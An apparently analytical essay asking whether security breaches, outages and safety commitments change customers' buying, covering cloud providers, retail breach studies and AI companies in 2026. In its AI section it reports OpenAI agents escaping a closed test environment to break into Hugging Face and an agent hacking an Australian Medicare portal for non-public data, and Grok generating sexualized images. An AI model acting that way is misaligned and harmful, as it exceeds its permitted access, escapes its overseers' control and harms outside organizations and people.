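That doesn't prove audits and encryption changed their minds. Some companies may have kept their worries but found the cloud too useful to refuse, particularly when employees began working from home during the pandemic. Others may have relaxed after watching their competitors use it for years without a disaster. A better test would compare providers that earned the same attestation at different times and see whether each provider's sales to cautious customers, such as banks and hospitals, rose after it earned the attestation. There seems to be no such study of the large providers.

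Any gain from reassuring these customers also went to the whole industry. When Amazon persuaded a nervous company that a well-run cloud could be safe, that company became a possible customer for Microsoft and Google too. A plane crash can have the opposite effect, hurting other airlines as well. A cloud provider could profit from customers' greater trust without being more secure than its competitors, as long as it was secure enough to be allowed to bid.

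## Whether cloud customers leave after a breach or an outage

Security audits helped cloud providers win over cautious customers, but few customers have left when a provider's security later failed. In four of the best-known cases, the provider's revenue kept growing by more than 20% a year:

| Provider | What went wrong | Revenue growth in the fiscal year before | Revenue growth in the year it became public |
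|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Theft of Capital One's data, 2019 | 47% | 37% |
| Microsoft's cloud business | Theft of US officials' email, 2023 | 22% | 23% |
| Snowflake | Thefts from customers' accounts, 2024 | 36% | 29% |
| CrowdStrike | Faulty update, 2024 | 36% | 29% |

Three of the four companies grew more slowly afterwards, but fast-growing companies usually slow down as they get bigger. To judge whether they lost business because of the failures, we need to look at what existing customers did.

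### Capital One and Snowflake

In March 2019 a former Amazon employee stole data that the bank Capital One kept on Amazon's cloud. Capital One had misconfigured a firewall, and she used it to get temporary login credentials from one of Amazon's internal services. The stolen files covered about 106 million people, mostly credit card customers and applicants.

Capital One bore most of the visible cost. Its shares fell by about 6% the day after it announced the theft. A regulator fined it $80 million, and it agreed to pay $190 million to settle a class action. Amazon said its cloud had worked as designed. Two US senators blamed Amazon too, because its competitors already had protection against this kind of attack. Amazon added its own that November.

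Capital One stayed with Amazon and closed the last of its own data centers in 2020. The research firm Gartner estimated that Amazon's share of worldwide revenue from rented computing infrastructure fell from 48% in 2018 to 45% in 2019 and 41% in 2020. But its share had already been falling before the breach, as Microsoft and others grew faster from a smaller base.

Snowflake stores and analyzes other companies' data. In spring 2024, criminals logged in to its customers' accounts with stolen passwords, some of them years old. The accounts did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Snowflake offered this protection but left customers to turn it on. Investigators identified about 165 customers whose data might have been exposed. One of them, AT&T, lost call and text records for nearly all of its mobile customers. Most of the people affected had never bought anything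 from Snowflake.

Snowflake charges mainly for usage, so an unhappy customer can cut back without canceling a contract. In January 2024, existing customers were spending 131% of what they had spent a year earlier. By January 2025, after the data thefts, the figure was 126%. It had fallen much faster in the year before the thefts, from 158% to 131%, so there is little sign that the thefts drove customers away.

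### The stolen Microsoft key

The Microsoft case is a better test, because the fault was clearly the provider's. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that hackers linked to China had obtained a key Microsoft used to sign the digital passes that let people into their email. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in 2021 but didn't. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let it open business and government accounts too.

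The hackers read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department discovered the theft on its own, using detailed access logs that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. British victims did not have these logs, which made their investigation harder.

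The board concluded that the theft "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that other major cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. Customers rarely get such a clear official statement that a supplier's rivals are safer.

Few customers seem to have left Microsoft because of the email breach. Its cloud revenue grew by 23% in both the year to June 2024 and the year to June 2025. According to Synergy Research Group, its share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was 23% in the second quarter of 2024, compared with 22% a year earlier. That share doesn't include email, but there seems to be no public record of a large government agency abandoning Microsoft's email because of the breach.

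### CrowdStrike's customers stayed but bought less

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on customers' computers and is managed from the cloud. On July 19, 2024, it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. No attacker was involved. The outage disrupted hospitals, banks and airlines. Delta canceled about 7,000 flights and estimated its losses at $500 million. Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike, according to the company's *Commitments and Contingencies*.

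CrowdStrike's gross retention, the share of existing subscription revenue it kept, was above 97% at the end of October, down less than half a percentage point, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Gross retention excludes any extra products that customers buy. Net retention, which includes them, fell further, from 119% in January 2024 to 112% a year later, according to the software data company Latka, and recovered to 115% by January 2026.

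CrowdStrike's subscriptions were worth about $3.4 billion a year in January 2024. If the outage caused the whole seven-point fall in net retention, it cost the company about $240 million in yearly revenue from those customers:

$3.4 billion × 7% ≈ $240 million

That estimate is probably high, since growth in sales to existing customers might have slowed anyway, but it leaves out new customers who chose a competitor. CrowdStrike acknowledges in its annual report (*Form 10-K*, 2026) that some customers canceled, did not renew or decided against buying, and that competitors "aggressively approached" its customers. Large companies took 15% longer to decide on purchases, according to Morningstar.

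After the outage, CrowdStrike offered customers discounts, extra products and longer subscriptions. Like an airline that cuts fares after a crash, it kept customers partly by earning less from them. In the three months to October 2024 it added $153 million to the yearly value of its subscriptions, down from $223 million in the same months of 2023. A year later it added $265 million, 19% more than in 2023. The 73% growth that CrowdStrike (2025) reported is measured against the unusually weak quarter in 2024.

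The shares fell by about a third in the two weeks after the outage but recovered quickly. Over the year to January 2025 they rose by 36%, compared with 28% for an index of large American technology companies.

### How market growth hides lost customers

A provider can lose customers and still report fast growth. Suppose a provider has $100 million in annual revenue and its customers increase their spending by 30% a year. If customers who account for $5 million of that revenue leave after a breach, spending by the rest grows from $95 million to $123.5 million, and the provider still reports 23.5% growth.

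CrowdStrike's recent growth may mean that customers forgave the outage, or only that they needed more security software than before. The company added a record $419 million to the yearly value of its subscriptions in the three months to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). In CrowdStrike's *Current Report* (2026) from that August, its chief executive credited its growth to companies realizing that they needed to secure their use of AI.

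Amazon's outage of October 20, 2025, is just as hard to interpret. A fault in the system that directs traffic to one of Amazon's databases disrupted thousands of apps and websites, some for most of the day. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 24% in that quarter, up from 20% in the quarter before. The outage didn't cause a mass departure of customers, but strong demand for AI computing would have hidden a modest loss.

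### Why customers stayed

Cloud customers rarely switch provider for any reason. Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that fewer than 1% did so each year.

The fee for moving data out is usually a small part of the cost of switching cloud providers. At Amazon's old list prices, moving a million gigabytes would have cost a little over $50,000, and the largest providers stopped charging departing customers in 2024. Rewriting software is much more expensive, because companies build their systems around one provider's databases and security tools. If 50 engineers costing $200,000 a year each spent a year on the move, their time would cost $10 million. The move could also cause an outage.

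Long contracts delay departures, and CrowdStrike's contracts usually last one to three years. If a third of a company's contracts expire each year and 9% of those customers leave, it still keeps 97% of its revenue. High retention in the first few months after a failure is therefore weak evidence of loyalty. But CrowdStrike reported that its gross retention had risen in the quarter to July 2026, two years after the outage. Many of the contracts in force during the outage had come up for renewal by then, so its customers evidently hadn't just been waiting for them to end.

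Disputes over fault may have helped Amazon and Snowflake keep customers. Under the usual division of responsibility, customers had to configure the firewall and turn on the extra login protection, so a company reading about these thefts could conclude that it needed better settings rather than a new provider. CrowdStrike and Microsoft argued that Delta's systems had slowed its recovery. But disputes over fault can't explain why customers stayed with Microsoft after the email theft, when the stolen key and the flaw were both Microsoft's.

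High switching costs probably explain more of why cloud customers stay after a breach or an outage, as they did for airlines that kept buying from Boeing. Switching costs are lower for CrowdStrike's software than for a whole cloud, because a company can replace the software without rebuilding the applications on its computers. Discounts and satisfaction with the product probably did more to keep CrowdStrike's customers.

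### When customers can switch easily

If cloud customers stayed only because switching is difficult, shoppers should react much more strongly to a breach, since they can easily use another store. But studies of what customers actually do have found much smaller effects than customers predict in surveys. In one survey, by the security company Cyberint and reported by Chain Store Age, 82% said they would abandon a finance app that leaked their personal information.

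In 2014 the American home improvement chain Home Depot disclosed that criminals had stolen 56 million customer card numbers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing*, used debit card data from a large bank to study 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks. They compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, with the 114 that were farther away. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen more at the stores near a Lowe's, where customers could easily switch.

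Hydari and colleagues found no such difference. Their estimate for sales is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 16% fall to a 19% rise. Their estimate for the number of visits is more precise, with an interval from a 5% fall to a 7% rise. These results suggest that a large shift to Lowe's is unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one. The study also could not detect a loss of customers who avoided Home Depot equally everywhere.

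Other studies have found limited reactions. Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018), in *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior*, compared a retailer's customers whose data had been stolen with those whose data had not. The affected customers spent less, but they moved to the retailer's other sales channels, so the retailer kept some of their business. Loyal customers reacted less.

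In Molitor's *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements*, a hospitality company's revenue fell for about two months after it disclosed a breach of more than 380 million records, then recovered. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* found that after a breach at an Indian food delivery platform, digital payments fell by 9% relative to cash. Customers who switch to cash are protecting themselves without leaving the company. The 9% gap disappeared within three months.

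Investors expect somewhat more lasting damage. *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018) is an event study of attacks on American companies from 2005 to 2017. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.84%, a loss of about $495 million for the average-sized company in the sample. When the attackers took financial information, such as card or Social Security numbers, the average was −1.09%. Other thefts had no significant effect.

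Kamiya, Kang and colleagues compared companies hit by cyberattacks with similar companies and found slower sales growth for three years after thefts of financial information, especially at large companies and retailers. The Home Depot result covers only about 11 weeks after the disclosure, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. The published version of their paper, *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (2021), found that shareholders lost much more than the attacks' direct costs, so investors probably expected some loss of business.

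Outages may worry investors more than data thefts do. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes a 2011 study in which the most significant share price falls followed attacks that interrupted service. This is plausible because customers notice an outage at once but may never connect a later fraud to the theft of their data. However, event studies like this one include only attacks that became public, and changes in disclosure laws make results from different periods hard to compare.

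### What made Microsoft change

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide program to improve security, in November 2023, less than three months after the US government said the board would investigate the email theft. In May 2024, a month after the board published its report, Microsoft expanded the program, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority.

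The board had also said that Nadella should hold senior managers accountable. That June, Microsoft's president told Congress that a third of the individual performance part of senior executives' bonuses would depend on cybersecurity. Nadella asked for a smaller bonus that year and received $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million, but his total pay still rose by 63% to $79.1 million, most of it in shares.

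Lost sales are the least likely explanation for these changes, because Microsoft's cloud revenue kept growing at the same rate. The timing suggests government pressure. Reputation probably mattered too, since Microsoft sells security products and Russian hackers had broken into its executives' email by January 2024. The US government is also a major customer, so Microsoft had a commercial reason to satisfy its critics in Washington even if no agency had left.

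Customers played a clearer part in Microsoft's shift toward security in 2002. The Code Red and Nimda worms had spread through its web server software the previous year, and Gartner had advised companies hit by both to consider replacing the software. They could switch to Apache, a free alternative. Bill Gates wrote in his "Trustworthy Computing" memo to employees that when new features conflicted with security, "we need to choose security". Microsoft then stopped most new work on Windows for about two months while thousands of engineers looked for flaws.

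The Cyber Safety Review Board quoted the memo 22 years later and concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from it. By then many customers relied on Microsoft for email, documents and logins together, which are much harder to replace than a web server. Microsoft therefore had less reason to fear losing them. The government's pressure may not last either, since the Trump administration dismissed all the board's members in January 2025.

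## How AI customers have responded to safety failures and safety commitments

Businesses can leave an AI company more easily than they can leave a cloud provider. Switching between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models costs very little, according to *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, a newsletter from the corporate card company Ramp. Buyers who cared strongly about safety could therefore choose between the two companies on that basis in 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organizations' computers and Anthropic lost a military contract because it insisted on limits to the military's use of its models.

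OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half in the quarter when the most serious break-in became public. Anthropic gained many customers after its dispute with the military, but it had already been gaining them quickly.

### OpenAI's agents break into other organizations

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed environment during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's employees did not know about it for several days. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

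Another break-in happened earlier but became public later. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. It first notified the Australian government on September 10, in an email that nobody there noticed until the next day, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

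The victims were outsiders, so most of OpenAI's customers had suffered no harm. Armour and colleagues found that investors barely reacted when financial firms' misconduct hurt third parties, and OpenAI's customers may have reacted just as little.

### What OpenAI's customers did next

Ramp publishes the share of American businesses using its platform that pay each AI company in a given month:

| Month in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Events |
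|---|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% | Medicare break-in, not yet public |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% | Hugging Face break-in becomes public |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% | First full month after the Hugging Face news |
| September | 40.6% | 43.7% | Medicare break-in becomes public |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | First full month after the Medicare news |

The June to August figures come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The October figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), and the September figures follow from the monthly changes he gives.

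Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grew by 1.5 percentage points in June, before either break-in was public, and by 1.3 points between June and October. OpenAI therefore fell further behind more slowly after the news than before it.

OpenAI's share did not grow in October, although the percentage of businesses paying for AI rose by one point from September. That could be a small reaction to the Medicare news. However, spending on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, rose by 2.1% at OpenAI that month and by only 0.5% at Anthropic.

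Ramp's shares are a crude measure of how customers reacted. They count a bakery with one subscription the same as a software company that spends millions, and Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two companies' revenue. Many businesses also buy from both. In October, 56.8% of businesses paid for some kind of AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both OpenAI and Anthropic:

40.6% + 44.8% − 56.8% = 28.6%

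Half of the businesses that paid for AI could have moved most of their work from OpenAI to Anthropic without changing either company's share.

A shift of that kind would show up in revenue, and OpenAI's grew from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). Business revenue doubled and made up about half of the total, which implies that it rose from roughly $2.5 billion to $5 billion while consumer revenue rose from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion. Businesses had more reason than consumers to worry about a security failure, but their spending grew much faster.

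The press got these figures from people familiar with what OpenAI told investors, and the company's numbers have been unreliable before. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Even so, the figures would have to be very wrong for the reported growth of nearly 50% to be a decline.

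OpenAI might have grown even faster without the break-ins. *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, from The Information, attributes the increase to newer models and business products. Strong demand for those could have hidden the loss of some worried customers, as it could have at cloud providers. According to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic also released a new model, Opus 5, on July 24, within days of the Hugging Face news. Both companies then cut their prices, and by September the average price of a million tokens had fallen 41% from its March peak. These simultaneous changes make it impossible to isolate a small effect of the break-ins from these data.

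The Hugging Face incident alarmed people in the industry. An executive at Presidio, a large IT services company, called it "extremely scary" (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. In July, the businesses in Ramp's data spent more on it than on Anthropic's most capable model, though most of that month came before the news.

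### Governments as customers and as regulators

Governments could have punished OpenAI by buying less from it, but Australia had little business to withdraw. Its first contract with OpenAI, signed in 2025, was worth $50,000, and Startup Daily's *OpenAI just won a 2nd Australian government contract* (2025) describes the second as small too. It's not clear whether any Australian agency canceled a contract after the Medicare break-in. The government did announce plans for an AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

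The US government has continued to buy from OpenAI. FedScoop reported that by early September 2026 OpenAI had a new agreement to supply ChatGPT models to federal employees until the end of 2028. Officials had probably begun negotiating before the Hugging Face break-in, but an agreement that long doesn't suggest much concern about OpenAI as a supplier.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable. The suit came too late to affect any of the sales figures above. If it leads to large damages or product restrictions, the break-ins could still become expensive for OpenAI, as the MAX crashes did for Boeing when regulators grounded the aircraft.

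### Grok after the image scandal

In early 2026 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused a scandal by producing sexualized images. The share of businesses in Ramp's data that were paying xAI was about the same in February as in January, but it was below 2%, so even a large proportional loss would have been hard to see.

The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, later increased its share of businesses from about 3% in June to 6.3% in October, when it gained more than either OpenAI or Anthropic. Kharazian attributes the growth to its coding product and a popular agent.

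This growth shows that the scandal did not stop businesses from buying from the company a few months later. It is weaker evidence of how the people most likely to object responded. A company buying a coding tool may never use the image generator, and Ramp's data don't cover consumers, who could have stopped using Grok without affecting these figures.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

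Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, shows how one customer responded to a safety commitment. Anthropic refused terms that lacked safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It lost its contract on February 27, 2026, and OpenAI quickly agreed to take its place. The work was worth up to $200 million, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires*.

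The Pentagon treated Anthropic's safety commitment as a reason not to buy. The lost contract was small for Anthropic, whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $185 million a day. But *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also blacklisted the company, which could have lost other government work as a result.

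Many consumers took Anthropic's side. Its chatbot, Claude, became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States on February 28 and remained so for at least four days. ChatGPT's American downloads rose 14% on Friday, February 27, then fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, according to Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. Sunday's downloads were therefore only about 6% below Thursday's.

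The most widely quoted figure was a 295% one-day increase in the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app. That means little without knowing how many people usually delete it each day. If one user in 2,000 normally does, the increase would bring that to about one in 500. ChatGPT also had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude, so Claude's user base could grow substantially even if only a small share of ChatGPT's users switched.

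Claude was already becoming more popular before the dispute peaked. 9to5Mac reported that it entered the top ten on the American App Store on February 13, after Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. The analytics company Similarweb estimated Claude's American downloads that week at about 20 times their January level, but cautioned that politics might not be the only cause, according to Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026).

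Download figures from a few days can't show how many new users stayed with Claude. The evidence that the backlash did no lasting harm to ChatGPT is stronger. OpenAI had just over 50 million subscribers in late February and more than 100 million paying users by the end of September. The two counts may not cover the same products, but an increase this large doesn't suggest that many people left for good.

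### Whether businesses moved to Anthropic because of the dispute

Anthropic's share of businesses in Ramp's data rose from 16.7% in December 2025 to 34.4% in April 2026, when it passed OpenAI for the first time, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Ramp's figures for both companies are about seven points higher from June, probably because of a change in method, so the later figures can't be compared with these. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* suggests that the backlash against OpenAI's military deal helped make Claude fashionable.

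The timing gives that explanation only limited support:

| Month in 2026 | Increase in Anthropic's share of businesses |
|---|---|
| January | 2.8 points |
| February | 4.9 points |
| March | 6.3 points |
| April | 3.8 points |

Anthropic lost its contract on the second-to-last day of February, so the dispute can explain very little of that month's increase. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) reports that the largest increase came in March. But February's increase was 2.1 points larger than January's, and if March's had been larger than February's by the same amount, it would have reached 7 points without any dispute.

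OpenAI's share fell by 2.9 percentage points in April. Some of the businesses that left may have taken a month or two to act on their objections to the military deal, while others probably left for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Okta, which manages employees' logins for other companies, also found that Anthropic overtook OpenAI that spring. It attributes the growth of AI companies' business accounts to more capable products.

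### Whether safety reassures corporate buyers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company's focus on safety has assured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than its competitors', according to Gioino. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying so, and the independent evidence is mixed.

Some of the evidence supports him. In early 2026 OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, was cheaper than Claude Code and about as good. Yet when businesses bought AI for the first time and chose between the two companies, about 70% picked Anthropic. They must have valued something besides price and benchmark performance. Trust is one possibility, though Ramp suggests that Claude had become "cool".

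Anthropic's reputation for safety can't by itself explain why its sales took off in 2026, because the company had held that reputation for years. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021 partly over safety, yet in early 2025 only about one in 25 businesses on Ramp was paying Anthropic. That reputation may have become more valuable as businesses began giving agents access to their code and files, where a mistake could do more damage.

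Anthropic's first customers are also hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim. If safety were the main attraction, cautious buyers such as banks and hospitals should have been among the first to choose Anthropic. According to Ramp, Anthropic's early customers were mostly engineers and enthusiasts, who are usually the least cautious buyers of new technology. Ramp's published figures record what businesses bought but don't include their reasons. Comparing Anthropic's share among regulated and unregulated businesses of similar size would test the claim better.

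Safeguards can also drive customers away. iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* reports that analysts dealing with the break-in switched to a Chinese model because of the guardrails on commercial ones. Their work was legitimate but resembled the hacking that the guardrails were meant to prevent. A model with fewer restrictions may be the better product for security specialists.

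### Distrust of AI and growing use

Americans are much warier of AI than their use of it suggests. Gioino cites polls from 2026 in which most respondents said AI was advancing too fast and more than three-quarters said they trusted it only rarely or sometimes. Nearly half of adults under 30 told Gallup that AI does more harm than good. Meanwhile, the share of businesses in Ramp's data paying for AI rose from 35% in March 2025 to 50.4% in March 2026 and 56.8% in October 2026.

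Surveys of companies give even higher figures. In a 2026 McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). But more than a third of respondents worked for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue, and a company can count as a user even if only one department uses AI.

The polls and the adoption figures measure different things. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast may still use it because their employer has paid for it or because colleagues use it. Someone who trusts it only sometimes may let it draft an email they can check, but not manage their bank account. So distrust may limit what people use AI for without reducing the number of users. A general worry that AI is advancing too fast also gives customers no particular reason to choose one company over another.

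## How far the older cases carry over to AI

People who argue about AI safety often draw seemingly opposite lessons from cars and airlines. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, writes that "American AI needs its Volvo moment", in which safety becomes a reason to choose American products. Gioino thinks Anthropic is hurting itself by talking about safety, because airlines learned long ago that such talk makes people think of danger. Neither industry's history is clear enough to support these arguments.

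### Arbel's "Volvo moment"

Arbel says Volvo saw that consumers cared about safety when its rivals did not, gave away the three-point belt in 1959 and became one of the world's most recognized car brands. That is a fair description of the brand, but it shows that safety pays only if the reputation also brought Volvo customers or higher prices, and there is little evidence that it did. Salesforce, which sells AI software to businesses, also claims on its blog that "safety sells", but in its own account of seat belts it credits laws with changing what people expected.

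Arbel's proposals depend less on Volvo than his slogan suggests, because he wants the government to create the reward for safety. He proposes a tax credit for safety research, modeled on the 1983 law that subsidized drugs for rare diseases, and priority in federal contracts for developers that lead on safety. He would also let developers charge modest royalties for their safety techniques, whereas Volvo charged none. Companies would need little of this help if safety already sold well.

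The proposal that would most directly make safety sell is a tax credit for customers of certified AI services, which Arbel suggests might be 10% of the price. A business that spent $1 million a year would get back $100,000, so a certified provider could charge about 11% more than an uncertified one without costing its customers more:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.10) ≈ 1.11

That is a modest advantage in a market where prices can fall by much more within months. A buyer who thought an uncertified model was much more capable would probably still choose it, just as the CIA paid more for the cloud it considered better.

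The government would also have to decide which services to certify. Arbel concedes that AI has no equivalent of the three-point seat belt yet, and that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A company could therefore appear to have made its model safer when it had only made it more capable. Federal purchasing doesn't always favor safety. Arbel cites Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War to show how much government contracts matter, but the government dropped Anthropic because of its safeguards.

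His evidence for prizes is weaker. He notes that workplaces in a federal safety recognition program have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. But if the program mainly attracts workplaces that are already safe, their injury rates would be low even if the program changed nothing.

### Whether Anthropic is repeating the airlines' mistake

Gioino's main example is an Anthropic television advertisement that showed a burning house, facial recognition scanning a crowd and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked "Can AI be trusted?" OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had thought it was satire. Gioino argues that most viewers would remember the dystopian future and blame every AI company for it, including Anthropic.

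Talk of danger would hurt Anthropic's sales only if it put off more customers than it attracted from rivals. Airlines believed it would put off more than it attracted, but the evidence for that is weak, and Gioino gives no sales figures for AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the public distrusts AI because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised.

The limited evidence on sales points the other way. Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States while Anthropic's concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance were widely reported in the news. This was coverage of a political dispute rather than advertising, but it linked the company to danger just as directly.

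In the 1930s, a traveler who feared a plane crash could take the train, but someone who fears that AI will eliminate jobs gains no protection by deleting a chatbot. That fear may affect how people vote more than what they buy. Anthropic may not see this as a drawback, since its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

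Gioino accepts that engineers, investors and corporate buyers saw Anthropic's warnings as a sign of diligence. Businesses have more reason than consumers to respond well to such warnings. A company that gives an agent access to its files will suffer if the agent deletes them, and it may employ people to check suppliers. Someone who asks a free chatbot for recipes has little to lose and no time to investigate.

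Businesses that check safety may still choose on other grounds. In a survey of 1,169 business decision-makers by the software review site G2, reported by CFO Dive, most companies had stricter requirements for AI-powered software than for other technology, yet nearly half of the buyers had switched providers to get better AI features. This resembles the cloud market, where suppliers had to meet security requirements to bid but won contracts for other reasons.

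### Which conditions AI meets

The older cases suggest six conditions that make safety more likely to affect a company's sales or costs:

| Condition | Older case | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers can see the difference in safety | Drivers can't judge crash protection from everyday use | Users notice frequent errors but not rare, serious failures |
| A trusted body gives a simple rating | An IIHS award raised demand for a car by an estimated 11% | Ratings exist, but no major buyer is known to rely on them |
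| People can trace a failure to one maker | Investigators traced the 737 MAX crashes to Boeing's software | Clear for OpenAI's break-ins, less clear when several companies supply one product |
| Customers can switch | Airlines and cloud customers found it slow and expensive | Switching between models is cheap |
| The harm falls on the buyer | A crash kills the airline's own passengers | Many victims are outsiders |
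| A regulator turns failures into costs | The MAX grounding cost Boeing billions | One brief shutdown, lawsuits and new state laws |

People use AI models so often that they soon notice one that makes frequent mistakes, but rare failures are harder to see. Customers could not have learned from ordinary use of OpenAI's models that its agents might break into another company.

It can also be hard to know whom to blame. In *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026), a consumer advocate warns that a toy may send a family's conversations to its manufacturer, the AI company behind it and other companies. If the toy gives a child dangerous advice, the parents may never learn whose model produced it.

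The condition that AI meets best is that customers can switch easily. Difficulty in switching therefore can't explain why businesses stayed with OpenAI after the break-ins. Most of them had probably suffered no harm and still liked the product. Easy switching also makes any gain from safety fragile. Fortune warned in a profile of Anthropic that market gains in AI can quickly disappear, so a reputation built over years might not keep customers when a rival releases a better model.

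Even well-informed buyers have little reason to pay to prevent harm to outsiders. Suppose a safer agent costs a business $20,000 more a year and prevents $100,000 in expected damage, of which $90,000 would have fallen on other people. The business itself would avoid only $10,000 in damage, so it chooses the cheaper agent, although the safer one would prevent far more damage than its extra cost. Sometimes customers want the harmful feature. Duffy reports in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* that Grok produced sexualized images of women and children because users asked it to undress them. For those users, a safeguard would make the product worse. Heavy cars create a similar conflict between buyers and everyone else. A rating that counted harm to outsiders, as the IIHS award does for pedestrians, could help, but only if buyers wanted the rating for other reasons.

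Regulators have so far imposed much smaller costs on AI companies than on Boeing. The closest equivalent to a grounding was in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model, Fable 5, within days of its release. *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections* (Montti, 2026) reports that the order cited national security and that Anthropic disputed the concerns behind it. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic's share of businesses in Ramp's data rose between June and July, so the suspension did no damage visible in that data. A longer suspension might drive away an AI company's customers faster than the grounding drove away Boeing's, because businesses can change models much more quickly than airlines can replace aircraft.

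Some people want courts to impose the cost instead, through strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its product causes even if nobody can prove it was careless. AI companies could then have to pay for damage to outsiders. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that this approach might not work and could discourage companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify.

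### How an AI safety rating works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the rating that looks most like a consumer's guide. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators range from test results to protection for whistleblowers. The institute also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six area grades.

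| Company | Grade | Score (A+ = 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

These letter grades are as easy to read as NHTSA's stars, and they hide differences in the same way. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points and received the same grade as Google DeepMind, which scored much lower.

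The Index also grades companies rather than individual products. Only four of its 37 indicators are benchmarks of how safely models behave, and the institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies say about themselves. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs, so they wouldn't help a hospital choose between two OpenAI models. They may still help a buyer decide which company to trust on matters that outsiders can't test.

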